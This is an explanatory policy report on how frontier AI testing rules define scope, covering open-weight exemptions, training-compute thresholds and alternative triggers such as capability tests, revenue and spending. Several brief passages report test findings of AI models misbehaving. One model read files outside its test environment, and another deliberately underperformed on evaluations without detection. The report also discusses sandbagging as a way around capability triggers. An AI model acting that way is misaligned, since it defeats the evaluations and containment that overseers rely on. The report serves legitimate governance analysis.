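# Scope thresholds and open-weight exemptions in frontier AI safety testing rules

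## What a scope rule has to decide

Frontier AI safety testing rules are laws and voluntary frameworks under which developers check their most capable AI models for dangerous abilities before release. Each needs a scope rule, which determines the models and developers the duties apply to. A covered model is one that falls within that scope. The usual target is the frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time, but "near" has no natural boundary, so drafters have to set one. They also have to decide whether to treat a model differently when anyone can download it, since its developer can no longer monitor, restrict or withdraw it.

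### Model weights and open release

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without its developer's help or knowledge. They can also fine-tune it (train it further) to add an ability or remove a safeguard.

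An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives access through a hosted service, such as a chatbot or a programming interface. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, list seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can query to models published with their data and code and no restrictions on use. Some developers let customers fine-tune closed models through the hosted service, and researchers have removed a closed model's protections that way, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes.

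"Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight". Most downloadable models come without their training code or data, and some, like Meta's Llama series, carry licence restrictions that open-source software normally lacks. An exemption for "open-source models", read strictly, would leave out most of the models that people call open source. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that access to the weights is what matters for risk, because users need the weights to repurpose a model. Licence terms are a weaker barrier. Chinese users allegedly used Meta's models for military purposes that the licence forbade.

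A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can recall them afterward. Hosting sites can take down their copies, which deters casual users, but other copies survive. The developer also can't make people install a fix. This loss of central control also brings the benefits of open weights. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines and keep patient data there, a small team can adapt one to a language that large companies neglect, and safety researchers can study the model's internals directly.

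### What pre-release testing looks for

Developers of frontier models focus on a few severe dangers. OpenAI's framework, in place since December 2023, tracks biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and AI's ability to improve itself. Testers also look for signs that a model might escape human control.

Testers for chemical and biological weapons risk want to know how much a model helps someone who lacks expertise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 distinguishes a lower level, where a model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon, from a higher level, where it could substitute for the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its model had reached the lower level but not the higher.

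Cyber tests measure whether a model can find unknown software flaws and turn them into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first OpenAI model to meet the company's "Critical" threshold. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that the model, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit new flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

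Tests of automated AI research measure how much a model could speed up building its successors. Anthropic rated its own model well below its human researchers in this area, and METR, an outside evaluation group, tested the model and agreed with the company's low estimate of the risk.

Loss of control covers models that exceed their instructions, deceive the people overseeing them or evade monitoring. Testers have found small incidents of this kind. An outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as low in severity. OpenAI found that Astra, when evaluators pushed it to do so, could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. The Astra finding also matters for scope, because some rules would use test scores to determine which models they cover.

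Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights, also show why public weights complicate scope rules. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic relaxes some of them in Mythos for vetted users. This arrangement depends on Anthropic running the model. If the company published the weights, anyone who downloaded them could run the model without its external filters, so the distinction between the two versions would disappear.

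### The parts of a scope rule

A scope rule has up to five parts: a measure, a threshold, a company filter, exemptions, and a power to add or remove models.

**The measure** is the quantity that sorts models. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, group the candidates under four heads:

- properties of the developer, such as head count
- the cost of building the model, including training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP
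- properties of the model itself, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities
- its impact, such as the number of people who use it

They recommend starting from the rule's purpose. A measure of company size makes sense if lawmakers want to spare start-ups, while results on cyber tests are more relevant if the concern is cyberattacks.

The measure that best fits a rule's purpose is often not available in time. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but gets test results only when there is a model to test, and learns the number of users only after release. A rule that requires testing before release therefore cannot depend on user numbers. It can use test results, but then some testing has to happen before anyone knows whether the duty to test applies. These timing problems are a large part of why lawmakers have relied on compute. Bommasani and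 colleagues would use compute, if at all, as an easy first filter and never alone.

A scope rule has to set a cut-off, which can be a number. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, used 10^26, ten times as much. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, included a training-cost threshold of $100 million. The White House's 2026 framework has no number and instead uses "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks. A person familiar with the official briefing told Fortune (2026) that neither term had a clear definition. Such vague terms don't go out of date, but a developer can't tell from them whether its next model is covered.

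**The company filter** exempts developers below a certain size even when their model exceeds the threshold. Such filters are common elsewhere in law. For example, the main US statute on wages and hours exempts businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue from its record-keeping duties. But they suit AI poorly. Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek, the Chinese company, as proof that a small organisation can build a hugely influential model, and add that Anthropic and OpenAI are themselves small by some conventional measures, such as head count. A filter based on total company size can also cover a huge manufacturer that is only experimenting with AI.

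**Exemptions** take out models or uses that would otherwise be in. The one for open-weight models is the most disputed.

**The power to add or remove models** lets a regulator correct the other four parts. Under the AI Act, the EU regulator can look past training compute to criteria such as a model's test results or its number of business users, and a scientific panel can raise an alert about a model that falls outside the numerical thresholds. Who first decides whether a rule applies also matters. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were in scope. This led to widespread "null compliance", in which outsiders see no sign of compliance and cannot tell whether the company is breaking the rule or was never subject to it.

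### Two exemptions that look alike

Two different provisions are called exemptions for open models, or defended as if they were. A capability exemption excuses a model because it is not capable enough to be worth testing, while an open-weight exemption excuses a model because its weights are public. The two overlap so much in practice that it is easy to miss where they differ.

This example uses a small model and a frontier model, each in an open and a closed version. The small open model is gpt-oss-20b, which has about 20 billion weights and was published by OpenAI in August 2025. The small closed model is a hypothetical version of gpt-oss-20b kept on OpenAI's servers. The frontier versions are two real models of similar capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) and Claude Fable 5.1 (closed). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on a common index and found that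 Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was on par with Claude Fable 5.1 when Kimi was released, 64 days after Claude. The example assumes that the capability threshold is somewhat below both frontier models.

| Model | Weights | Capability exemption only | Open-weight exemption only | Both exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Public | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Imaginary closed twin | Private | Exempt | Must test | Exempt |
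| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Public | Must test | Exempt | Exempt |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Private | Must test | Must test | Must test |

The two exemptions give different results for the small closed model and the frontier open one. Once a rule has a capability exemption, adding an open-weight exemption changes only the row for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It makes no difference to university labs or hobbyists, whose models the capability exemption already covers. In mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and even among the ten most downloaded, some were about 400 times larger than others. Only a handful of open-weight models are near the frontier, and the argument over open-weight exemptions is about those models.

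An open-weight exemption can also mean that a less capable model is tested while a more capable one is not. Franzen (2026), in *'Better than DeepSeek'*, reported that in September 2026 Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46 on a widely used capability index, while the closed Grok 4.6 scored 44. Under a rule with a cut-off of 43 and an open-weight exemption, Grok would have faced testing and MiMo would not.

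Whether a model qualifies for a capability exemption still depends on the measure used. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored close to leading closed models on popular benchmarks, but an independent British test found its cyber capabilities far behind theirs, according to the news site The Decoder. A capability exemption might have kept K3 in scope if it were based on general benchmarks but exempted it if it were based on cyber tests.

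### Four ways to treat open-weight models

**Full exemption** puts open-weight models outside the testing rule however capable they are. The clearest case is the White House's voluntary framework, which covers only closed models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering extending it to open-weight models. A government can get close to the same result without writing an exemption. A Chinese draft of October 2026 would require official approval before companies share frontier models abroad, but *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) notes that open-source technologies would get approval automatically. They would still be subject to the approval requirement, so a later government could start refusing them.

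A **conditional exemption** excuses open-weight models from some duties until they cross a stated threshold. The EU's AI Act gives qualifying open-source models lighter documentation duties until they count as posing systemic risk.

**Equal treatment** applies the same test to every model, regardless of how the developer releases it. China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover both open and closed models, though Özcan and colleagues observe that they mostly address issues such as content control and intellectual property. Among rules aimed at frontier models, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act determines coverage by training compute and company revenue.

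**Extra duties** hold open-weight models to a stricter standard. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a proposal for developers and not a law, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that the capability levels that trigger action before release should be more conservative for open weights, because access controls can't reduce part of the risk after release. The proposal carries some weight because one of the two organisations behind it, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes models itself. The extra duty could also be a different kind of test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI ran a similar test on its gpt-oss models and reported that the versions it had tampered with stayed below its high capability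 thresholds.

A rule that applies the same duties to open and closed models can still treat their developers unequally. Developers of closed models rely heavily on content filters and on enforcing their usage policies, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that none of these methods gives reliable assurance once the weights are released. If a rule lets developers respond to a bad test result by adding filters, only closed developers can use that option. If it requires them to monitor use or withdraw a faulty model, open developers cannot comply, so the rule effectively bans open release of the models it covers. A drafter who wants equal treatment has to check whether a developer could still perform each duty after releasing the weights.

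### What a badly drawn scope costs

A scope that is too wide imposes compliance costs on developers whose models pose little danger. Large companies can absorb these costs, but small ones may give up, which deprives the public of what they would have built and leaves the field to the incumbents. A regulator with a fixed staff also has less time for each dangerous model. For open weights, the loss can be greater than the compliance costs, because a developer who finds the duties too heavy may keep the model closed, and then nobody outside can adapt or examine it. The Singapore Consensus warns that keeping some models closed might hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power.

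If the scope is too narrow, a dangerous model can reach the public without review. If trouble then appears, the developer of a closed model may be able to fix it by adding safeguards or shutting off access, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot. A narrow scope also skews competition. Some observers of the White House framework told Fortune that leaving out open-weight models could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. A developer near the threshold might also publish its weights partly to avoid review.

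One way to weigh the two errors is by marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. On this view, a scope rule can safely exempt an open-weight model that offers an attacker nothing new. Bengio and colleagues argue that marginal risk is hard to estimate in advance, and that a series of releases, each adding only a little risk, can add up to a large increase that nobody assessed as a whole. The baseline also changes as new models are released. Raschka found that several flagship open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind the best closed ones at release, so an ability that only a closed model has today may be freely downloadable within half a year. Later open models with that ability will then count as adding no risk from it.

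## Measuring training compute and setting the number

Most scope rules for frontier models have used training compute as their main measure. An early example, President Biden's 2023 executive order, required developers to tell the US government about any model they were training with more than 10^26 operations, how they were protecting its weights, and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before any publicly known model had crossed the higher threshold. According to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a forecast from the non-profit research institute Epoch AI, the first to do so was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released a month later.

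### Why regulators began with compute

A compute threshold lets a regulator ask for a risk assessment before a large training run starts, because the developer has to reserve chips and money in advance. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) defends compute thresholds but concedes that a rule based on dangerous abilities would be more direct. However, test results come only after training, and by then someone may have stolen the weights.

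Compute is also expensive, which keeps most developers out of scope without a separate exemption. A run of 10^25 FLOP cost tens of millions of dollars in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025). Belfield argues that any company able to pay for a frontier run can also afford compliance, which would cost a small fraction of what development does.

Training compute roughly tracks capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single capability scale. Within each of three generations of Llama models, where Meta had used the same methods and data, capability rose roughly with the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore added about the same amount, on average about 0.39 points, which is a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. However, the same amount of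 compute yields different capability in models from different years or developers, and many objections to compute thresholds are based on this.

### Calculating a model's training compute

For language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that it processes during training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the model forward takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

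Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the European Union's figure of 10^25, and a bit over a third of the US order's 10^26.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. These "mixture-of-experts" models contain many sub-networks and send each token through a few of them. The formula then needs the number of active parameters, the ones that actually process a given token. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

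6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the EU figure. Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and well over the EU figure. A scope rule can avoid this mistake by defining training compute as the operations the developer actually performed and accepting the formula as one way to estimate them.

DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and beat it on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, with less than a tenth of the training compute. DeepSeek would have had to train a model of that design on about 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as it used, to reach 10^25 FLOP.

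### How many models cross each line

In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it estimated had used at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were below that threshold but might have reached it. It put two of the 33 above 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a much less certain 1.5 × 10^26. The list counts a model and its fine-tuned variants as one. It doesn't mark which models are open-weight, but developers have published the weights of at least four: Llama 3.1 405B, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, Mistral Large 2 and Grok-2. The largest training run of known size is Grok 4's, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

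Forecasters expect the number of models above these compute thresholds to grow quickly. Epoch AI's forecast for 10^26 FLOP covers notable models, such as those that set a record or attract many users, and uses three scenarios for investment and competition. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a range for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP.

| Threshold | By | Low | Middle | High |
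|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| 10^25 FLOP | End of 2028 | 103 | not given | 306 |

The number of covered models rises because developers keep increasing training compute, which has grown fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, if a threshold matches the largest training run when it is set, the largest run two years later will use 25 times as much compute as the threshold. A regulator that planned for a handful of covered models a year would then have dozens of them, many well behind the frontier.

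Regulators could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run. In the middle scenario of its forecast, Epoch AI expects 11 notable models in 2030 to use more than a tenth of the compute of that year's largest run, which is a manageable number. But a developer would need to know how much compute its rivals had used, and most keep that secret.

### Falling compute requirements

A fixed threshold also becomes too narrow, because the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling as developers find better algorithms, clean up their training data and improve the later stages of training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as the company's GPT-3 from 2020 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

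If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a constant factor each year, the time until a less compute-intensive model catches up is:

years = log(size of the gap) ÷ log(yearly factor)

If the training compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, it falls tenfold in about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3). An ability that first appeared in a model at the US threshold of 10^26 operations would by then need only 10^25. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the same calculation in hardware, where a model that took 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

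Costs fall even faster because chips are also improving. Epoch AI found that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Combined with a threefold annual gain in efficiency, that would cut the price of a $100 million training run to about $5 million in two years.

Threefold is an older estimate, and current ones vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates between roughly threefold and fourfold, and Bengio and colleagues give a range of twofold to sixfold. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is sixfold, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. In February 2026 Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, raised the best guess to tenfold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, after allowing for all stages of training. Ho put an 80% chance on the true figure being between twofold and fiftyfold.

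There are outliers on both sides. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only 1.6-fold a year, but it measures algorithms alone and holds data and model size fixed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is the high outlier and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development. The paper looks at the most efficient model to reach each level of capability and finds a fall of 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

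| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to close a tenfold gap | Compute needed after two years for an ability that took 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 4.9 years | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| Older estimate | 3× | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 1 year | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| MIRI | 16–60× | 7–10 months | 2.8 × 10^22 to 3.9 × 10^23 |

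All of these figures are uncertain, because researchers often have to guess how much compute a model used. Developers can also train a model to do well on benchmarks without making it equally good at real work, which makes progress look faster than it is.

It is also unclear whether small developers benefit as much as large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data. Both help more in larger runs. In the paper's experiments, the Transformer's advantage over an older design grew from 6-fold to 26-fold as compute increased 30-fold. If that pattern holds, a developer that stays well below the threshold gains less than the headline rate, and the threshold stays useful for longer. But the experiments used tiny models, and the conclusions depend on extrapolating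 across five orders of magnitude. Ho also points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily.

For a drafter, the disagreement matters less than it seems, because even on Gundlach's figure, a fixed threshold is off by a factor of ten within five years. Many statutes go longer than that without amendment.

The harder problem is that the two trends require opposite corrections. A threshold meant to cover the frontier has to rise about fivefold a year, while one meant to catch a particular dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, has to fall as fast as training becomes more efficient. Starting from 10^26, the frontier threshold would be 2.5 × 10^27 after two years. The ability threshold would be 1.1 × 10^25 if it fell threefold a year, or 10^24 if it fell tenfold.

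Belfield expects the threshold to rise, so that it affects only a small number of systems. One could defend this on the grounds that earlier frontier models have already been tested for the abilities that drop below the line. That argument works reasonably well for closed models, but less well when the first model with an ability was closed and the next one is open-weight, because the tests of the first may have relied on safeguards that developers can't keep in place on the second. The delay between the two can be short. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on a cyber index from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier.

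### Compute that the threshold misses

The formula covers pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers now follow it with a good deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Generating those attempts, including the failed ones, also takes compute. If a rule doesn't define how to count this stage, each developer may count it differently.

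Even when all training compute is counted, it doesn't reliably rank models by capability. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training on a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 scored 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5, a difference of about one year's progress at the frontier.

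Users can also get more out of a model by using more compute when they run it, either by letting it reason for longer or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the EU, US and British approaches and found that none attached any duty to run-time compute. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that uses more compute at run time. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but thresholds based on training compute alone do have this gap.

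Adding run-time compute to the total would barely change it. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so DeepSeek-V3 needs about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token. A thousand attempts at a problem, each 100,000 tokens long, would take 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP, or about two millionths of the compute used to train the model. That extra compute could change whether the model solves the problem, but it would never move the model across a threshold. It would be better to give the model plenty of run-time compute when testing it.

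Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, creates a similar problem. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97% of the performance of the language model it learned from and took only 3% of the compute. Counting only the new model's training compute leaves out the compute used to train the older one. Including both would be fairer, but the developer may have no way to find out the older model's figure if another company owns it. The same difficulty arises when developers train on large amounts of AI-written text. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimates for this reason.

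A single threshold also suits some kinds of model better than others. Epoch AI found no biology, audio or game-playing models above 10^25 FLOP, and judged that the leading image generators were below that level too. A threshold chosen with language models in mind therefore exempts specialised biology models, whatever they can do, which is why the US order set a separate cut-off for them. Other laws also set different thresholds for different categories. Bommasani and colleagues cite a US air pollution programme that requires a permit at 100 tons of emissions a year for certain kinds of plant, such as chemical works, and at 250 tons for the rest.

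### Undisclosed figures

Many developers don't publish the numbers needed for the formula. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, only nine have what it calls a high-precision estimate, and eight have no figure. Epoch included those eight because of their performance and the hardware their developers had. In its wider database, Epoch treats a "confident" estimate as accurate to within a factor of 3 and a "speculative" one to within a factor of 30. The EU and US thresholds differ by a factor of 10, which is less than the margin on a speculative estimate.

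When a developer discloses too little about a model's training, Epoch estimates the compute from the model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would put it above a threshold of 10^25. The method is also somewhat circular, since it uses test results to estimate compute, and compute was meant to predict capability without testing.

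Open weights provide only part of the information needed to estimate training compute. Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters but can't tell from the files how many tokens it processed in training. xAI published the weights of Grok-1, which has 314 billion parameters, 79 billion of them active, but *synthetic pretraining tracker* (Tramel, 2026) lists its training token count as undisclosed.

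A regulator is better placed than outside researchers to determine training compute, since it can order developers to keep records and hand them over. Checking those records is harder. Bommasani and colleagues note that it may require monitoring the computers a developer uses, whereas an outside group with access to a model can repeat a safety test.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept many of these criticisms but argue that compute only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and that other evidence can then determine which duties apply. Ansari thinks thresholds miss a great deal but still finds them useful for this purpose. Sara Hooker, whose work Ansari discusses, argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is too unstable to rely on.

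The California Report accepts compute only as a first filter and sets out how to compare it with other measures. Besides timing, Bommasani and colleagues consider how much people agree on how to calculate a measure and whether outsiders can check it. There is fairly good agreement on how to calculate compute, although reinforcement learning and distillation have made the calculation harder, and outsiders can check the figure only with help from whoever runs the data centre. Other measures include test results, though experts don't yet agree on which tests to trust, and the number of users, which the developer of an open-weight model may never learn. Bommasani and colleagues also warn that any threshold draws a sharp line through risks that vary continuously. They want lawmakers to be able to replace the measure as well as update the number.

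A filter that covers too few models is worse than one that covers too many. A brief review can release the developer of a harmless model from further duties, but a dangerous model that the filter misses gets no review.

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below both the EU and US thresholds. DeepSeek used V3 to build R1, a reasoning model that seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months. Whether or not R1 was dangerous, a regulator would have wanted to examine it, and a filter at either threshold would not have flagged it.

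Lowering the filter to 10^24 FLOP would have caught V3, which used about 3 × 10^24, but it would also have caught more models overall. In May 2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and knew of at least 324 that had probably used more than 10^23, so a filter at 10^24 would have caught somewhere between those two numbers. A regulator could handle that many if the first step were a short notice and a standard set of quick tests, but not if every model needed months of expert evaluation. If compute requirements fall tenfold a year, a developer could match V3 a year later with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so even the lower filter would soon miss models that capable.

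The filter argument therefore holds only if the threshold is well below the level at which lawmakers expect danger, the first step requires little of developers, and the regulator can extend the rules to a model below the threshold. If crossing the threshold immediately triggers the full set of duties, lawmakers will face pressure to set it high, and it will miss efficient models like V3.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) bases its main definition on performance instead of training compute. It counts a general-purpose model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available. This definition keeps up with the field without amendment, and it would cover an efficient model that a compute threshold misses. But someone has to measure a model's performance before knowing whether the definition applies to it.

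## Using capability tests, revenue and spending as triggers

Capability tests are one alternative to training compute as a trigger. Revenue and spending figures require no tests, but they describe the developer, and a regulator can learn little about the model from them. Drafters could also use training cost or the number of users.

| Trigger | Who can check it | When it is known | How a developer could stay under it |
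|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed score on capability tests | Anyone with access to the model | Late in training or afterward | Skip the tests, or make the model underperform |
| Distance behind the best model | Anyone with access to both models' scores | After training, and it changes when rivals release models | Underperform on the chosen tests |
| Company revenue | Auditors and tax authorities | After the financial year ends | Give the model away, or book the income elsewhere |
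| Research spending | Auditors with access to the accounts | Partly in advance, from budgets | Split the spending between companies, or label it as something else |
| Training cost | Auditors, with technical help | Roughly before training, exactly afterward | Leave out failed runs, earlier models or data |
| Number of users | Whoever hosts the model | After release | Spread users across versions of the model |

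### Fixed capability tests

A capability threshold can be a score on a named test or a description of an ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without human guidance. It is the trigger most directly related to the danger lawmakers have in mind. It also treats open and closed models alike. Results for open-weight models are easier to check because anyone can download the model and repeat the test.

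A capability trigger is circular because a developer has to test a model to find out whether it must test the model. A developer that doesn't look for dangerous abilities won't learn that the rule applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, call this a perverse incentive, and a harmful one because the public depends on large developers for much of what it knows about the risks. They add that dangerous abilities may first appear during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that experts still disagree about which abilities should count.

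In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler propose using compute as a first filter. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues agree in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, and see capability tests as a promising complement. This approach removes the circularity, because crossing the compute threshold is enough to require the tests, but it still misses efficient models such as DeepSeek-V3.

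Another option is a cheap screening test for a wider group of models. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) designed one for the EU in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. It uses existing benchmarks in general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so a statistical method called principal components analysis can weight the benchmarks and combine the scores into a single measure of general capability. The regulator chooses a reference model, and any model that scores above it counts as highly capable. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the method every six months and having a group of experts choose the benchmarks.

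A screening test of this kind costs far less than a full evaluation for biological or cyber risks, but it can misjudge a specific danger. It could overstate the cyber risk of a model like Kimi K3, whose cyber skills lagged behind its general scores. It could also miss a specialised model with poor general scores and one dangerous skill, which is a more serious error because that model would then skip the full evaluation.

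Developers could also deliberately make their models underperform on the tests, and Hobbhahn and colleagues include measures against this. General benchmarks are partly protected because developers advertise high scores to attract customers, and a regulator can compare the advertised score with the reported one. This protection is much weaker for a test of weapons knowledge, where a low score does the developer no commercial harm.

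A statute could also presume that an untested model is covered until its developer shows otherwise. The developer would then gain nothing by avoiding the test. The presumption would still need a lower limit, or even students who train small models would have to prove them harmless.

### Distance behind the best model

A relative threshold compares a model with the frontier rather than with a fixed score. Brundage and colleagues set the limit at one year and use a broad set of general benchmarks for the comparison. They note that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The EU's AI Act contains the same idea without a time limit. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by reference to the most advanced models.

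Suppose the best model today scores 60 on some index and the best model a year ago scored 50. Any model that scores at least 50 is then within a year of the frontier. If progress slows and the best model next year scores only 62, the cut-off rises from 50 to 60, and a model has to be within two points of the leader to be covered. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown would leave very few systems in scope and that a sudden acceleration would bring in many.

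In the same example, a model that scores 55 is covered this year and exempt next year, although its abilities haven't changed. A relative threshold therefore suits a rule about new and poorly understood abilities, but not one about a known danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, which is just as dangerous when better models exist.

The length of the lag also determines which open-weight models the rule covers. A one-year limit would cover the flagship open-weight models that Raschka found to be two to six months behind, but a three-month limit would exempt many of them even without an explicit open-weight exemption.

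Brundage and colleagues limit their auditing proposal to closed models, because they designed it around secure access to information that a developer keeps private. A lawmaker who wants to cover open-weight models can still borrow their definition, which depends only on performance. They also suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks, to cover specialised models that do poorly on general tests.

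### Company revenue

Revenue is easy to check, since companies already keep accounts and auditors examine them. It also indicates whether a developer can afford to comply. But a rule based on last year's revenue can miss a new company's first frontier model, because the company has had nothing to sell.

Anthropic's proposal counts income derived from AI toward its revenue threshold, while California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act counts the gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates together, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. AI revenue fits the purpose better but is easier to manipulate than gross revenue. For example, a company that uses its model to improve a search engine could record the resulting income as advertising.

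There is also no agreed figure. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) gave a revenue cut-off of around $100 million as an example. The company's proposal eleven months later used $500 million.

A developer can stay below a revenue threshold most simply by giving its model away, as many open-weight developers already do. Other companies can host the model and charge for access, and that income appears in their accounts rather than the developer's. A revenue test therefore favours open-weight developers, even if nobody intended it to.

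### Research spending and training cost

Research spending rises before a model exists, so it works better than revenue for a rule about testing before release. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The clause on planned spending matters most for a new company that has just raised money.

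A developer could try to divide the spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, for example through the common-control tests in banking law. They add that splitting the spending would be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier. A rule also has to specify whether buying chips counts as research spending. Anthropic mentioned research or capital spending in its 2025 example, but only research and development in its 2026 version.

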